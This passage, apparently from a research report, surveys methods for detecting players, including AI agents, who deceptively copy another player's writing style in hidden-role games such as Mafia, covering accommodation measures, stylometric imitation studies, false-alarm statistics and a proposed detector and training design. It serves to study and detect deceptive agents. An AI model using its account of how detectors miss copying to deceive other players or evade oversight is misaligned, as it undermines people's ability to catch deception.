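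The difference between the two directions, $\text{Acc}_{(a,b)} - \text{Acc}_{(b,a)}$, indicates who influences whom. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that one user in a pair typically accommodated more than the other, and that the difference was significant for all 14 word classes. But they tested this by taking the larger and the smaller of the two estimates within each pair and checking whether the larger ones were higher on average. Two noisy estimates are almost never equal, so the test would find a difference even if every pair were perfectly balanced. The noise was considerable, because they required only ten replies for each estimate. A detector that only reports which of two players accommodated more has the same flaw, since it will pick one even when the pair is balanced.

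A more basic weakness for this task is that the measure detects immediate echoes and could miss a thorough imitation. Suppose Carla hedges in half of her messages, and Ana, who never used to hedge, starts hedging in half of hers. If Ana spreads her hedges evenly, regardless of what Carla has just written, her chance of hedging is 0.5 in both terms and her accommodation is zero, even though she has copied Carla's hedging rate exactly. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues say they study only adaptation from one turn to the next and treat long-term change as a separate phenomenon. A detector of copying needs to measure both, so it also has to compare Ana's current rates with her earlier ones.

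Group chat also makes it unclear which message Ana is replying to. On Twitter each reply is linked to a tweet, but in Mafia everyone writes into one stream. Doyle and colleagues mention two solutions: reconstructing the threads, or treating a message as a reply to everything before it. The second would make it hard to tell whether Ana is following Carla or someone who has already picked up Carla's habits.

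### How common features distort the score

Accommodation scores aren't comparable between features that differ in how common they are. If Ana already hedges in 90% of her replies, her score can't exceed 0.10, however closely she follows Carla. Carla's own habits limit it as well. Write A for "Carla's message showed the feature" and B for "Ana's reply showed it". Doyle and colleagues show that the score equals

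$$(1 - P(A))\,\bigl(P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\bigr)$$

The term in the second bracket is the effect we want to measure, and the first bracket shrinks it. If Carla uses a feature in 95% of her messages, only a twentieth of the effect is left. Such near-constant habits make her recognizable, so the score is least sensitive to the features that are most useful to copy.

To avoid this, Doyle and colleagues measure adaptation in log-odds:

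$$\operatorname{logit} P(B \mid \text{not } A) = \beta, \qquad \operatorname{logit} P(B \mid A) = \beta + \alpha$$

Here β reflects how often Ana uses the feature when Carla hasn't just used it, and α measures how much Ana adapts to Carla. In the hedging example, Ana's odds of hedging are 1 to 1 after Carla hedges and 1 to 4 otherwise, so α is the logarithm of 4, about 1.4. In the table, α is always 1, and the feature is rare, moderately common or very common for both players.

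| Carla's rate, and Ana's when Carla hasn't just used the feature | Ana's rate after Carla used it | Accommodation score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 0.119 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.116 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.006 |

Ana adapts equally strongly in every row, but the last score is about a twentieth of the others.

The measure records only whether a message contains a feature, which works for tweets. Agents' messages are often so long that nearly every one contains an article and a preposition. For messages that long, it would be better to use rates per 100 words or to count each sentence separately.

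Doyle and colleagues also wanted a measure that works when a pair has exchanged only a few messages. Their model assumes that most pairs adapt to a similar degree, and pulls each pair's estimate towards the average unless there is strong evidence that the pair differs. In simulations with about five exchanges per pair, the model consistently recovered the true adaptation for both rare and common features, while the subtractive score didn't. When the model is used to catch copiers, its assumption prevents false alarms based on three or four messages, but also makes a single unusual pair look more normal than it is.

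### Do deceivers match other people more?

A high matching score would be suspicious in itself if liars reliably matched their partners more than honest people do, but the evidence for that is mixed. In *On Lying and Being Lied To*, Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008) had pairs of students who didn't know each other chat by text about four topics, such as the most significant person in their lives. One student in each pair had to lie about two of the topics, without the other knowing. The abstract gives the number of transcripts as 242, but the method section gives 264, which matches 33 usable pairs with two speakers and four topics.

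The researchers counted 11 features, including word count, questions, pronouns and negations, and correlated the liars' counts with their partners' across pairs. The average correlation was 0.33 for the deceptive conversations and 0.19 for the truthful ones, but the difference isn't statistically significant. When the experimenters had told the liars that lying well was an important skill, more of the individual correlations were significant than in any other condition. Word count had by far the strongest correlation (0.78 overall), but it reflects the length of the conversation more than anyone's style.

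Hancock and colleagues interpret the correlation between liars' language and their partners' in two ways. In the abstract, they say that the deceived partners matched the liars. In the discussion, they suggest that motivated liars may have matched their partners on purpose, to seem credible. The correlation fits either account, but there is some reason to favour the first, because the partners' language also changed when they were being lied to. They used more words about the senses, as the liars did, and somewhat fewer first-person pronouns. Since they didn't know about the lies, they had no reason of their own to change and may have followed the liars. In a game, a detector that finds two players unusually alike and labels the deceiver as the copier could therefore be wrong about who copied whom.

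The study also couldn't have detected copied typing habits, because the researchers corrected the spelling and added missing full stops and question marks before counting anything.

Other deceivers match people's language less than honest people do, so low similarity doesn't show that someone is honest. Richardson and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which insiders who were trying to steal information matched their co-workers' language far less than the other employees did, and the gap widened over time. The insiders may have been distancing themselves from the group or preoccupied with the theft.

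*Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* (2023) comes closer to a hidden-role game. In 22 groups, nearly all of five people, participants discussed by video which of several job candidates to hire. Two members of each group were secretly spies tasked with getting a weak candidate hired, and they succeeded in half the groups. The researchers coded by hand who spoke about which candidate, whether they were for or against, and in what order. The paper reports that the spies used an "echoing" strategy, in which a spy joined in supporting a candidate after another member had already done so. Echoing copies the content of what someone said, and a spy could do it in a completely different style.

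This is weak evidence even about content. The researchers counted 172 times when the discussion turned to another candidate or someone disagreed about the current one. Spies initiated 63 of these, or 37%, which the researchers interpret as a sign of caution. But spies made up about 40% of the participants, so 37% is roughly what we would expect if they behaved like everyone else. In the groups that hired a weak candidate, the share was 29 out of 85, or 34%, which is also within the range expected by chance.

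The study included six measures of language, and only one differed between the two sides: spies spoke in a more complex way. The best combination of measures classified 63.6% of people correctly, compared with about 60% for calling everyone honest. The researchers suggest that the spies may have matched the other members' language, but they didn't test this, since none of the six measures compares one speaker with another.

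### Testing for excess similarity

A detector should look for excess similarity, meaning more similarity to a target than honest players show in the same situation. Several comparisons together rule out most innocent explanations, though no single comparison rules out all of them.

The most useful one is between Ana's writing before and after she has read Carla's messages. It deals with a shared background or a shared model, because that similarity is there from the start. Suppose Ana's similarity to Carla rises from 0.80 to 0.93 during a game, while honest players' similarity to a comparable target rises by 0.06 on average. The excess is

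$$(0.93 - 0.80) - 0.06 = 0.07$$

Whether 0.07 is a large difference depends on how much the honest players vary. In Mafia, it can also be hard to find a sample of Ana's speech from before she and Carla interacted, since everyone starts talking at once. Ana's earlier games can provide one, ideally games in which she had the same role and Carla wasn't present. If the player is an agent, a researcher can generate such games by running it at other tables.

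To find out whose style changed, the detector can compare Ana's late messages with Carla's early ones, and Carla's late messages with Ana's early ones. If the similarity is 0.92 in the first comparison and 0.81 in the second, Ana has moved towards Carla's early style. If both similarities have gone up, each player has adopted some of the other's style, as people who get on well often do.

Ana's style should also have moved more towards Carla's than towards the other players'. If it has moved towards all six, she has probably picked up the table's general manner, whether deliberately or not. But a larger move towards Carla isn't suspicious when Carla leads the discussion and everyone is moving towards her. It is fairer to compare Ana's move with how far the other players have moved towards Carla. During a game the detector doesn't know which of them are honest, but most are, so the median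 player's move is a reasonable estimate of an honest player's.

Shuffled data can show how much similarity arises without contact between two players. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues paired random tweets into "fake turns" and compared them with real exchanges. In a game, one could pair Ana's replies with messages that Carla posted at other times in the same meeting. This keeps both players' habits and much of the topic but breaks the link between message and answer. Pairing players from different games who never met shows how alike people or agents are just because they play the same game or run on the same model.

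With agents, researchers can also replay a moment from the game. They can give Ana the same transcript twice, once unchanged and once with Carla's messages reworded in a different style, and generate many replies to each version. If Ana's style changes with Carla's, Ana is responding to it. They can then repeat the test with Ana assigned to the honest side. If Ana follows Carla's style only when Ana is mafia, ordinary accommodation is no longer a good explanation. The test requires control over the agent, so researchers can use it to study copying and check a detector, but the other players can't use it during a game.

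The pattern of the changes might also help. Doyle and colleagues note that ordinary accommodation is usually incomplete, that people may converge in one respect while diverging in another, and that near-complete accommodation can seem cloying or mocking. An agent that suddenly adopted Carla's punctuation, message length and slang together would be doing something unusual among people. Zeng and Nini interpret earlier research as showing that language models tend to reproduce surface features of a writer's style rather than deeper ones. If so, a copying agent's conspicuous habits would shift a lot while its use of function words changed little. So far this is only a plausible idea, and honest agents may adapt in the same uneven way.

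### One high score among 21 pairs

Suppose the scores of many honest pairs average 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a new game with seven players, Ana and Carla score 0.93, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the average. If the scores of honest pairs follow a normal distribution, about 5.5% of them are at least that high.

This looks fairly suspicious until one remembers that seven players form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If all 21 are behaving honestly, the expected number with a score of 0.93 or more is

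$$21 \times 0.055 \approx 1.15$$

So a typical game would contain about one such pair even if nobody were copying. If the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.945^{21}$, or about 69%. They aren't independent, because each player belongs to six pairs. A player with a very average style may score high with several others at once, so false alarms will tend to come in clusters.

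The usual way to limit false alarms is to raise the threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a game at or below 5%, the detector could limit the chance for each of the 21 pairs to 0.05/21, or about 0.24%. That puts the threshold 2.8 standard deviations above the average, at 0.99. Style matching can't exceed 1, so this detector would hardly ever flag anyone. A directional measure compares 42 ordered pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 5.5% per pair would produce more than two false alarms per game on average.

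Testing fewer pairs reduces the expected number of false alarms. If the players' votes and messages show that Carla is the most trusted player, the researcher can test only whether someone is copying her. That leaves six candidates and an expected 0.33 false alarms at 0.93. If other evidence had already pointed to Ana, there would be only one test, with the original 5.5% chance of a false alarm. The researcher has to choose which pairs to test before anyone looks at the similarity scores. Picking the highest-scoring pair and then finding reasons to have suspected it carries the same risk of a false alarm as testing all 21 pairs.

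Longer logs would also help if much of the spread among honest pairs comes from short samples. If they reduced the standard deviation to 0.025, a score of 0.93 would be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and only about one honest game in 70 would contain such a pair.

### Choosing the rival explanation

A count of false alarms describes only honest pairs. To weigh the evidence for copying, one also has to ask how often copiers would get such a score. The likelihood ratio combines the two:

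$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{Ana is copying Carla})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{a rival explanation})}$$

A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable if Ana is copying as it is if the rival explanation is true. The odds that Ana is copying also depend on how common copying is, so they may not be ten to one.

In authorship verification, the rival explanation is normally that someone else wrote the text. Two of the methods that Zeng and Nini tested illustrate how to include this possibility in the calculation.

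The impostors method compares a disputed text with samples by the suspected author and with texts by "impostors", which in authorship research means innocent writers who serve as decoys, unlike the impostors in Among Us. The ranking-based version favours impostors whose writing is close to the suspected author's, which makes the test harder. In each round, it picks a random set of features and impostors and ranks the suspected author among the impostors by similarity to the disputed text. A suspected author who consistently ranks near the top probably wrote the text. Zeng and Nini used 25 rounds, with settings of 300 features and 100 impostors.

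LambdaG works with sentence structure. After masking the content words, it learns from an author's texts how likely each function word or symbol is to follow the ones before it, and calls the result a grammar model. It learns similar models from a reference population of other writers. In simplified form, the score of a text is

$$\lambda = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{author's grammar}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{reference grammar})$$

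If Carla follows "I" with "was" twice as often as the reference writers do, each "I was" in the text adds the logarithm of 2 to her score. A positive total is evidence that Carla wrote the text.

Both methods would test whether Ana's messages resemble Carla's more than other writers' texts do. If the impostors or reference writers are random people from the internet, Ana's messages will often be closer to Carla's even if Ana is honest. Unlike the random writers, Ana plays the same game as Carla, has been reading her messages and may run on the same model. The alternative to deliberate copying has to be that Ana is an honest player who has adapted to Carla in the usual way. The impostor and reference texts should therefore come from honest players who have talked with Carla, or with a similarly trusted player, for about as long as Ana has.

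The choice can change the result greatly. In the earlier example, the score was 0.93, and honest pairs averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If pairs with a copier average 0.92 (standard deviation 0.04), random strangers average 0.70 (standard deviation 0.08), and all three groups follow normal distributions, the densities at 0.93 are about 9.7 for copiers, 2.2 for honest pairs and 0.08 for strangers. The likelihood ratio for copying is then about 120 against strangers, which sounds like strong evidence, but only about 4 against honest pairs. The figures for copiers and strangers are invented, but the two ratios differ in this way whenever honest players at one table write more alike than strangers do.

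The numerator of the ratio also needs to change, from how probable a text is if Carla wrote it, which authorship methods estimate, to how probable it is if an agent is deliberately copying her. Without this change, as GPT-4o's failed imitations suggest, an agent could deliberately copy Carla and still get a ratio well below 1.

Zeng and Nini turn each method's raw scores into likelihood ratios with a logistic regression fit to cases where the author is known. The same step would work for copying, but the regression would have to be fit to two groups of players, honest ones who had only talked with the target and ones known to be imitating the target.

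## Building a classifier for imitation

A detector with measurements of style and a baseline for ordinary similarity still needs a weight for each measurement. A classifier learns these weights from labelled examples. Around 2012, researchers built several classifiers to recognize people imitating a famous novelist, and some reported near-perfect scores. Those scores depended heavily on how the researchers collected the texts, so the studies are most useful for showing what to avoid when building a classifier for games.

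### Imitating Cormac McCarthy

The closest precedent is a study of human writers. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012) asked whether a text can reveal that its writer was hiding their usual style, even if nobody can identify the writer. They used texts by 68 people, 12 from an earlier study and 56 recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Everyone supplied existing writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while disguising their style. In the other, they described a day in their life in the third person, imitating Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*.

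The classifier labeled each text as regular, imitated or disguised. It used 707 features, of which 422 were function words and parts of speech, 156 concerned words (such as their length and the most common phrases), 90 concerned characters, and 39 were digits, punctuation marks and other symbols. The classifier was a support vector machine, which treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Afroz and colleagues divided the texts into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

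| Kind of text | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Imitated | 87.2% | 82.9% | 85.0% |
| Disguised | 93.2% | 86.1% | 89.5% |
| All texts | | | 96.6% |

Precision is the share of texts with a given label that deserve it, recall is the share of texts of that kind that the classifier finds, and the F-measure combines the two:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

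The paper's headline figure of 96.6% is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects imitation. The three F-measures average to 96.6% only if roughly 87% of the texts were regular. A cruder classifier in the same study, with just nine features such as sentence length and readability, found only 43.9% of the imitations and still scored 89% overall.

### What the classifier may have learned

Even the 85% for imitation may overstate how well the classifier detects it. All the regular texts were existing formal writing, while all the imitations were new third-person accounts of somebody's day, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the subject or the occasion. The most informative features for imitations included "he", "she", "her" and "herself", which the instructions practically required. They also included "whats" and "wanna", which look more like hurried typing by people paid a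 small fee than like McCarthy's style.

Afroz and colleagues replied to this objection that the classifier did about as well without the features that depend on content, and that most of the informative features were function words. But the use of function words can depend on the task too. Anyone who describes their day in the third person will write "she" or "he" more often, whether or not they are imitating a novelist.

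The same problem affects their claim that hiding one's style resembles lying. They tried 20 features from research on lie detection, including pronouns and sentence length, and got an F-measure of 75.3% for imitations. The task changed the pronouns, and McCarthy's short sentences probably explain why the imitators wrote shorter ones, as the paper acknowledges.

Cues to lying are also weak in general. In the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Computational Approaches to Deception Detection* (2012), Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues pooled 13 studies that had counted categories of words in true and false statements. On average, liars and truth-tellers differed by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations per category. If a cue follows a normal distribution in both groups, a difference of 0.13 lets a classifier guess correctly about 53% of the time. The largest difference, 0.36 for exclusive words such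 as "but", would give 57%. Adding such cues to a detector of copying would probably help little and make it more likely to confuse copying with lying.

Afroz and colleagues then tested the classifier on 33 winning entries from two contests, one for imitating Ernest Hemingway and one for imitating William Faulkner. The classifier, which was trained on McCarthy imitations, recognized only 57.1% of the entries as imitations. Afroz and colleagues suspect that it had become too specialized in McCarthy, and recommend training on imitations of several authors, and on the actual target if it is known.

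The contestants differed from the original participants in more than the author they imitated. They chose their own subjects, most were professional writers, and the prizes included trips to Italy and Memphis, while the original participants were paid five dollars. The contestants were also better imitators. When another classifier had to choose between McCarthy, Hemingway and Faulkner, it attributed 84% of the Hemingway imitations to Hemingway and 67% of the Faulkner imitations to Faulkner. It attributed only 47% of the original participants' imitations to McCarthy, not far above the one third expected by chance.

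After retraining on the contest texts, the classifier found 93.9% of the imitations. But the regular texts in this test were excerpts from Hemingway and Faulkner, so it only had to distinguish their writing from everyone else's.

### A false persona

Afroz and colleagues also applied their classifier to a real hoax. In 2010 an American man, Thomas MacMaster, started a blog called "A Gay Girl in Damascus" as Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American woman he had invented. News outlets published email interviews with Amina. When a supposed cousin announced that the Syrian police had abducted her, thousands of people campaigned on her behalf. MacMaster had been posting as Amina in an online discussion group since 2006, and had also posted there under his own name.

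The classifier labelled all the discussion posts as regular. It missed most of the hoax, flagging only 35 of 248 blog excerpts (14%) as imitated or disguised. Afroz and colleagues attributed these to chance. That may be too dismissive, since the classifier had wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the regular texts in the main experiment, but a political blog also differs from school essays in many ways unrelated to disguise.

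Ordinary authorship attribution was more successful. A classifier choosing between MacMaster, his wife (also a suspect) and the "Amina" of the discussion group attributed 54% of the blog excerpts to MacMaster, only ten excerpts to his wife, and the rest to Amina. In the discussion group, MacMaster had kept his own style and Amina's so distinct that the same method attributed none of her posts to him. Afroz and colleagues conclude that a false style is hard to maintain for long.

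The case supports comparing players with their own earlier writing, but this works only if that writing is genuine. If Ana has copied Carla in every game on record, her logs contain no sample of how she writes when she isn't copying.

### Other ways to build it

Juola (2012), in *Detecting Stylistic Deception*, used a much simpler method on the texts of the 12 writers from the earlier study. His program counted three-character sequences and gave each new text the label of the most similar text in the training data. He kept three of the writers out of training, and the program correctly labelled 5 of their 6 imitated or disguised texts and 22 of their 28 honest ones. Labelling every text "honest" would have been right slightly more often (28 times out of 34 instead of 27), but would have missed all 6 imitated or disguised texts.

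The program caught all three imitations of McCarthy. Some were closer to other people's imitated or disguised texts than to McCarthy's own prose, which Juola takes as a sign that people share an idea of how somebody else writes. A simpler explanation is that the imitators had all written about a day in their lives, and three-character sequences include pieces of topic words. Keeping the training and test writers separate was a good precaution, but both sets of texts still had the same target and subjects.

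Pearl and Steyvers, in *Detecting authorship deception* (2012), found a way to apply what a classifier learns about some authors to others. Their classifier receives a questioned text together with known texts by one author and decides whether the same person wrote them. It doesn't use the raw value x of a feature. It uses

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid \text{writers in general})}{p(x \mid \text{this author})}$$

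If a certain rate of exclamation marks is four times as likely for Carla as for players in general, the result is log(1/4), or about −1.4. This number means the same thing for any feature and any player, so the classifier can learn how much evidence exclamation marks provide without learning how often Carla uses them.

Pearl and Steyvers trained the classifier on 1,646 bloggers and tested it on 548 others. Using 81 style features and 50 topic features, it reached an AUC of 0.89. They call this 89% accuracy, but at the best setting the classifier caught 81% of texts by a different author and wrongly rejected 19% of genuine ones. The topic features alone reached an AUC of 0.83, which again shows how much a classifier can learn from subject matter. None of the bloggers was known to be imitating anyone.

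The classifier also separated McCarthy's writing from 12 imitations without error, as did all five simpler methods. The imitators had changed their sentence length and use of verbs, but not by enough. Their variety of vocabulary and use of adjectives stayed close to their normal writing. But the classifier had to decide only whether McCarthy wrote a text, so it should also reject a text that sounds nothing like him. This test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier could detect a player moving towards a target's style.

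A classifier isn't always necessary. Dinu, Niculae and Șulea (2012), in *Pastiche detection based on stopword rankings*, grouped Romanian novels by similarity without any labelled examples. The target was Mateiu Caragiale, who died in 1936 and left a novel unfinished. They ranked the 120 most common words by frequency in each book, and measured the distance between two books as

$$D = \sum_w |r_1(w) - r_2(w)|$$

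where $r_1(w)$ and $r_2(w)$ are the ranks of the word w. A word that is second in one book and fourth in the other adds 2. The program then merged the most similar books into larger and larger groups. When two groups remained, one contained Caragiale's books and the other contained those of four later writers whom critics consider close to him in style. One of the four, Ion Iovan, had copied many phrases from Caragiale word for word, but this didn't move his book into Caragiale's group.

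Dinu and colleagues conclude that the imitators were closer to one another than to their target, and that known imitators can therefore help expose a new one. But the later writers worked decades after Caragiale, so the program may just have separated two periods of Romanian prose. One of these writers, Ștefan Agopian, never tried to continue the novel.

A follow-up study provides a better model for games. In the 1970s Radu Albala, another of the four, claimed to have discovered the ending of Caragiale's novel, but later admitted he had written it himself. *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability* (Dinu, Florescu and Dinu, 2025) compared this ending with Albala's other works and with attempts by six language models. Of all Albala's texts, the ending was the closest to Caragiale's style and the furthest from Albala's usual one. A support vector machine still gave Albala a 57% probability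 of being its author, compared with 28% for Caragiale and 15% for the language models.

This is only one text, and the classifier had trained on just 15. Still, it shows that a detector of copying could look for a writer who has moved towards the target and away from their own habits but remains recognizable.

### What a missing control group hides

In the McCarthy experiments, nobody wrote a new piece on the set subject in their normal style. Without such a control group, we cannot tell how much of a text's difference from regular writing comes from the imitation and how much from the task.

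Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, show how large the effect of the task can be. They repeated a related experiment by Brennan and colleagues (2012), which had used the same writing tasks to test whether disguise and imitation protect a writer from authorship attribution. In the original, everyone disguised their style when describing their neighbourhood and imitated McCarthy when describing their day. In the replication, everyone described their neighbourhood, and the researchers randomly assigned 27 participants to disguise their style, 17 to imitate McCarthy and 21 to write without either instruction.

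With ten candidates, a classifier identified the right author 37% of the time for the control group, 22% for the imitators and 14% for those who disguised their style. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Imitation therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The original experiment had no control group. Its baseline was accuracy on people's existing writing, which was about 82% with 40 candidates. In the replication, accuracy on the control group was 30% with 20 candidates, although having fewer candidates should have made the task easier. The comparison is rough because the two groups of writers differ, but much of the drop seems to occur when people write something new on a set subject, even if they aren't trying to hide their style.

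The replication also reversed one of the original results, with disguise now protecting writers better than imitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to imitate McCarthy when writers narrate their day than when they describe their neighbourhood. The groups are too small to settle this. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for every comparison with the control group, but these seem to come from 1,000 overlapping selections of candidates from the same few writers, so they are weak evidence of how other writers would do.

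The replication tested authorship attribution, not Afroz and colleagues' classifier for imitation, but they trained that classifier on texts with the same flaw. If ordinary essays on a set subject look very different from people's existing writing, a classifier can learn that difference and appear to detect imitation.

### A procedure for games

The procedure below combines parts of these studies with the measures of style and ordinary similarity described earlier. Nobody appears to have built or tested the whole system.

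1. Choose which pairs of players to score, and how much text each score requires, before looking at any results.
2. Make two copies of each player's messages. Mask the topic words in one copy and use it to measure style. Leave the other intact, because it preserves typing habits and reused phrases.
3. Build a baseline for each player from messages they wrote before reading the target's, preferably in earlier games with the same role. For each feature, record the player's usual rate and how much it varies.
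4. Measure how far the player's later messages have moved from this baseline towards the style of each possible target.
5. Subtract the movement that honest players show in comparable games. The remainder is the excess similarity.
6. Look for phrases that the target used first and the player used later. Give rare phrases more weight, and ignore those that are common in other games.
7. Measure how far the player has lost the habits that used to distinguish them from other players.
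8. Combine the excess similarity, the reused phrases and the lost habits into one score for each ordered pair, using a classifier trained on games in which the researchers know who was copying.

For step 4, write b for Ana's baseline rates, a for her later rates and c for Carla's baseline rates. A simple measure of movement is

$$m = \frac{(a-b)\cdot(c-b)}{\lVert c-b\rVert^2}$$

It is 0 if Ana hasn't moved in Carla's direction and 1 if she has covered the whole distance. In the earlier example with "I", "the" and "so", Ana's rates went from 2, 6 and 3 to 6, 3 and 2, while Carla's were 6, 2 and 3. Then

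$$m = \frac{4\cdot 4 + (-3)\cdot(-4) + (-1)\cdot 0}{4^2 + (-4)^2 + 0^2} = \frac{28}{32} \approx 0.88$$

So Ana has closed 88% of the gap. If she had changed only her use of "so", m would be 0, because she and Carla used that word equally often at the start. A real detector would use many more features and first put them on a common scale, as Burrows's Delta does.

Ana can also appear to move towards Carla by chance. If she happened to write "I" unusually rarely in her baseline, her rate will probably rise later, which will look like a step towards Carla. Honest players' scores contain the same effect, so step 5 removes most of it, provided their baselines contain about as much text as Ana's. If honest players close 20% of the gap on average, Ana's excess is 0.68.

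The measure is unreliable when Ana and Carla write alike from the start, as two agents running on the same model may. The denominator is then close to zero, so tiny changes produce huge values of m. In that case the detector should report that it can't score the pair.

For step 6, suppose Carla says that an alibi has "more holes than a colander", and Ana uses the phrase a day later. If the phrase occurs in one of 2,000 other games, it could add log 2,000, or 7.6, to the score for reuse. "Who are we voting" might occur in half of all games and would add only log 2, or 0.7. The detector should remove reused phrases from Ana's messages before measuring her style, so they don't count twice. As Iovan's book shows, a writer can reuse many phrases without matching the target's function words.

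Step 7 can use Pearl and Steyvers's formula, with Ana as the author. Suppose Ana, unlike the other players, used to write "lol" in most of her messages. The result for this feature is negative while she keeps doing so and positive once she stops. She may have stopped because Carla never writes "lol", or because the group has just accused her of murder and she doesn't feel like joking. A lost habit therefore counts as evidence of copying only if Ana's style has also moved closer to Carla's. The two measures overlap, since dropping "lol" already makes Ana's style more like Carla's.

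A logistic regression is a sensible first choice for step 8:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{copying}) = w_0 + w_1 E + w_2 R + w_3 L$$

E is the excess similarity, R the reuse and L the loss of habits, and training sets the weights. Because this classifier has only four weights to learn, it is less likely to overfit the training data than one with 707 features. Researchers can also see why a score is high. But the classifier could miss patterns that a more flexible one would find, so it makes sense to train a support vector machine on the same games and compare the two.

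### Labels for copying

The role labels in game logs are unsuitable for training an imitation classifier because they identify which players are deceivers, not which players copy others. A classifier trained to separate mafia from bystanders would pick up any difference between the two groups, such as how often they name other players. The labels would also be wrong for mafia members who copied nobody and bystanders who copied someone.

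If researchers create labels by instructing agents, both honest and deceptive players should receive each kind of instruction, which gives six combinations:

| Role | Told to copy a named player | Told not to copy anyone | No instruction about style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Copying without deception | Neither copying nor deception | Ordinary accommodation |
| Deceptive | Copying in order to deceive | Deception without copying | Whatever deceivers do by themselves |

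The training data needs to include both honest players who copy and deceptive players who don't. If every copier were deceptive, or every deceptive player copied, the classifier could use signs of a player's role instead of signs of copying.

Agents told not to copy are the clearest negative examples, but they may deliberately write unlike everyone else. A classifier trained with only these as negatives might then mistake ordinary accommodation for copying. Honest players without an instruction provide a more realistic comparison, although a few may copy someone on their own initiative. Deceptive players without an instruction have no reliable label, so they shouldn't be used for training, but they can show whether deceptive agents copy styles when nobody tells them to.

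The instructions should differ as little as possible in other ways. An agent told to copy Carla will probably pay more attention to her messages, and may pick up her theories as well as her style. Telling other agents to follow Carla's arguments closely, without mentioning style, would help separate the two effects. The researchers should also choose the target at random. If they always chose the most talkative player, the classifier could learn to flag anyone who resembles a talkative player.

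Each participant in the replication wrote only one essay. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that it would have been cheaper to have each person write several, with the subject and strategy assigned at random each time. This design suits agents because the same agent can play many games under different instructions. It also lets researchers compare Ana when she is copying with Ana when she isn't. Running 60 games for each of the six combinations would take 360 games, about a third of the number that Milkowski and Weninger ran.

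These labels record what an agent was told to do, not whether it succeeded. Some agents will ignore the instruction or imitate badly, as GPT-4o often did. Removing them would make the classifier look better than it is, because the only imitators left would be the successful ones. A researcher can instead check whether the agents told to copy shifted towards their targets' style more than the other agents did, on average. If they didn't, the data contain little imitation for a classifier to learn.

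### Separating training from testing

All the messages from a game should go into either the training set or the test set. Splitting them randomly would give misleading results because messages from the same game share events, jokes and phrases, which the classifier could use to recognize the game instead of detecting imitation. Players in the same game also aren't independent examples, because copying can spread. If Ana copies Carla, Dev may pick up the same habits from Ana.

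The test should also use targets that did not appear in training. Afroz and colleagues trained a classifier on a single target, McCarthy, and it may partly have detected McCarthy-like prose. If Carla is the target in every training game, the classifier may learn to flag short, dry messages like hers, and would then flag an honest player who has always written that way. Afroz and colleagues advise training on the known target, which is still reasonable if the detector only has to protect Carla, but the results would then apply only to her.

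New agents are necessary because language models have recognizable styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* reports that most models' imitations occupied a region of the style space largely separate from that of the writers they imitated. If one model did all the copying in the training games, a classifier could learn to recognize that model. Every model should therefore play in all six combinations, and at least one should appear only in the test.

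Mixing people and agents creates a similar risk. *A Girl Has A Name* (2020) uses differences in smoothness between human writing and altered text to detect that someone has disguised a text's style. These differences could help if all the honest players were people, but they might not in a game between agents.

The classifier should also be trained and tested on different methods of copying. Gröndahl and Asokan describe a study in which paid amateurs wrote vague fake reviews and experts wrote detailed ones, so a classifier trained on the amateurs' reviews could miss the experts'. For agents, the training data could include both prompted and fine-tuned copiers, and one test could use a method left out of the training data.

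Some earlier studies tested on different writers from those they trained on. Pearl and Steyvers tested on new bloggers, and Zeng and Nini randomly assigned 30 of their Twitter users to training and the other 30 to testing. Games are more complicated to split this way because each involves several players. With six models, for example, researchers could let four play only training games and two play only test games, and give the targets different writing styles in each set. If there are too few models for this, they can leave out one at a time, train on games among the rest and test on games in which the omitted model does the copying. They should choose the features and set the threshold using only the training games.

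Testing the classifier in stages would show what it depends on. The researchers could start with new games between familiar agents and targets, then introduce new targets, and finally new agents. If accuracy drops sharply when the targets change, the classifier has mostly learned the old targets.

Two further checks can reveal whether the labels leak into the data. One is to train a classifier on only the topic words that masking removes. If it can still identify the copiers, the instructions have changed what the agents talk about. The other is to train a classifier on Ana's messages without Carla's. It may learn that agents under instruction write more stiffly or suddenly change their punctuation, but it cannot compare Ana with her target. If it does almost as well as the full detector, the full detector may not be using the similarity to Carla either.

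## How far a detector's verdict can be trusted

Suppose a detector that has done well on new games, new targets and new agents flags 80% of copiers and 10% of honest players. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a detector of copying. In a game of seven with one deceptive player, a flagged player could still easily be honest, because there are six honest players the detector could wrongly flag.

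### One deceptive player among seven

In 100 such games there are 100 deceptive players and 600 honest ones. If every deceptive player copies someone, the detector flags 80 of the 100 and 60 of the 600. The probability that a flagged player is deceptive is

$$\frac{80}{80+60} \approx 57\%$$

Some deceptive players won't copy anyone. Suppose only half do, and the detector flags the rest as rarely as it flags honest players. The 50 copiers then produce 40 flags and the other 50 deceptive players produce 5, so the probability falls to

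$$\frac{40+5}{40+5+60} = \frac{45}{105} \approx 43\%$$

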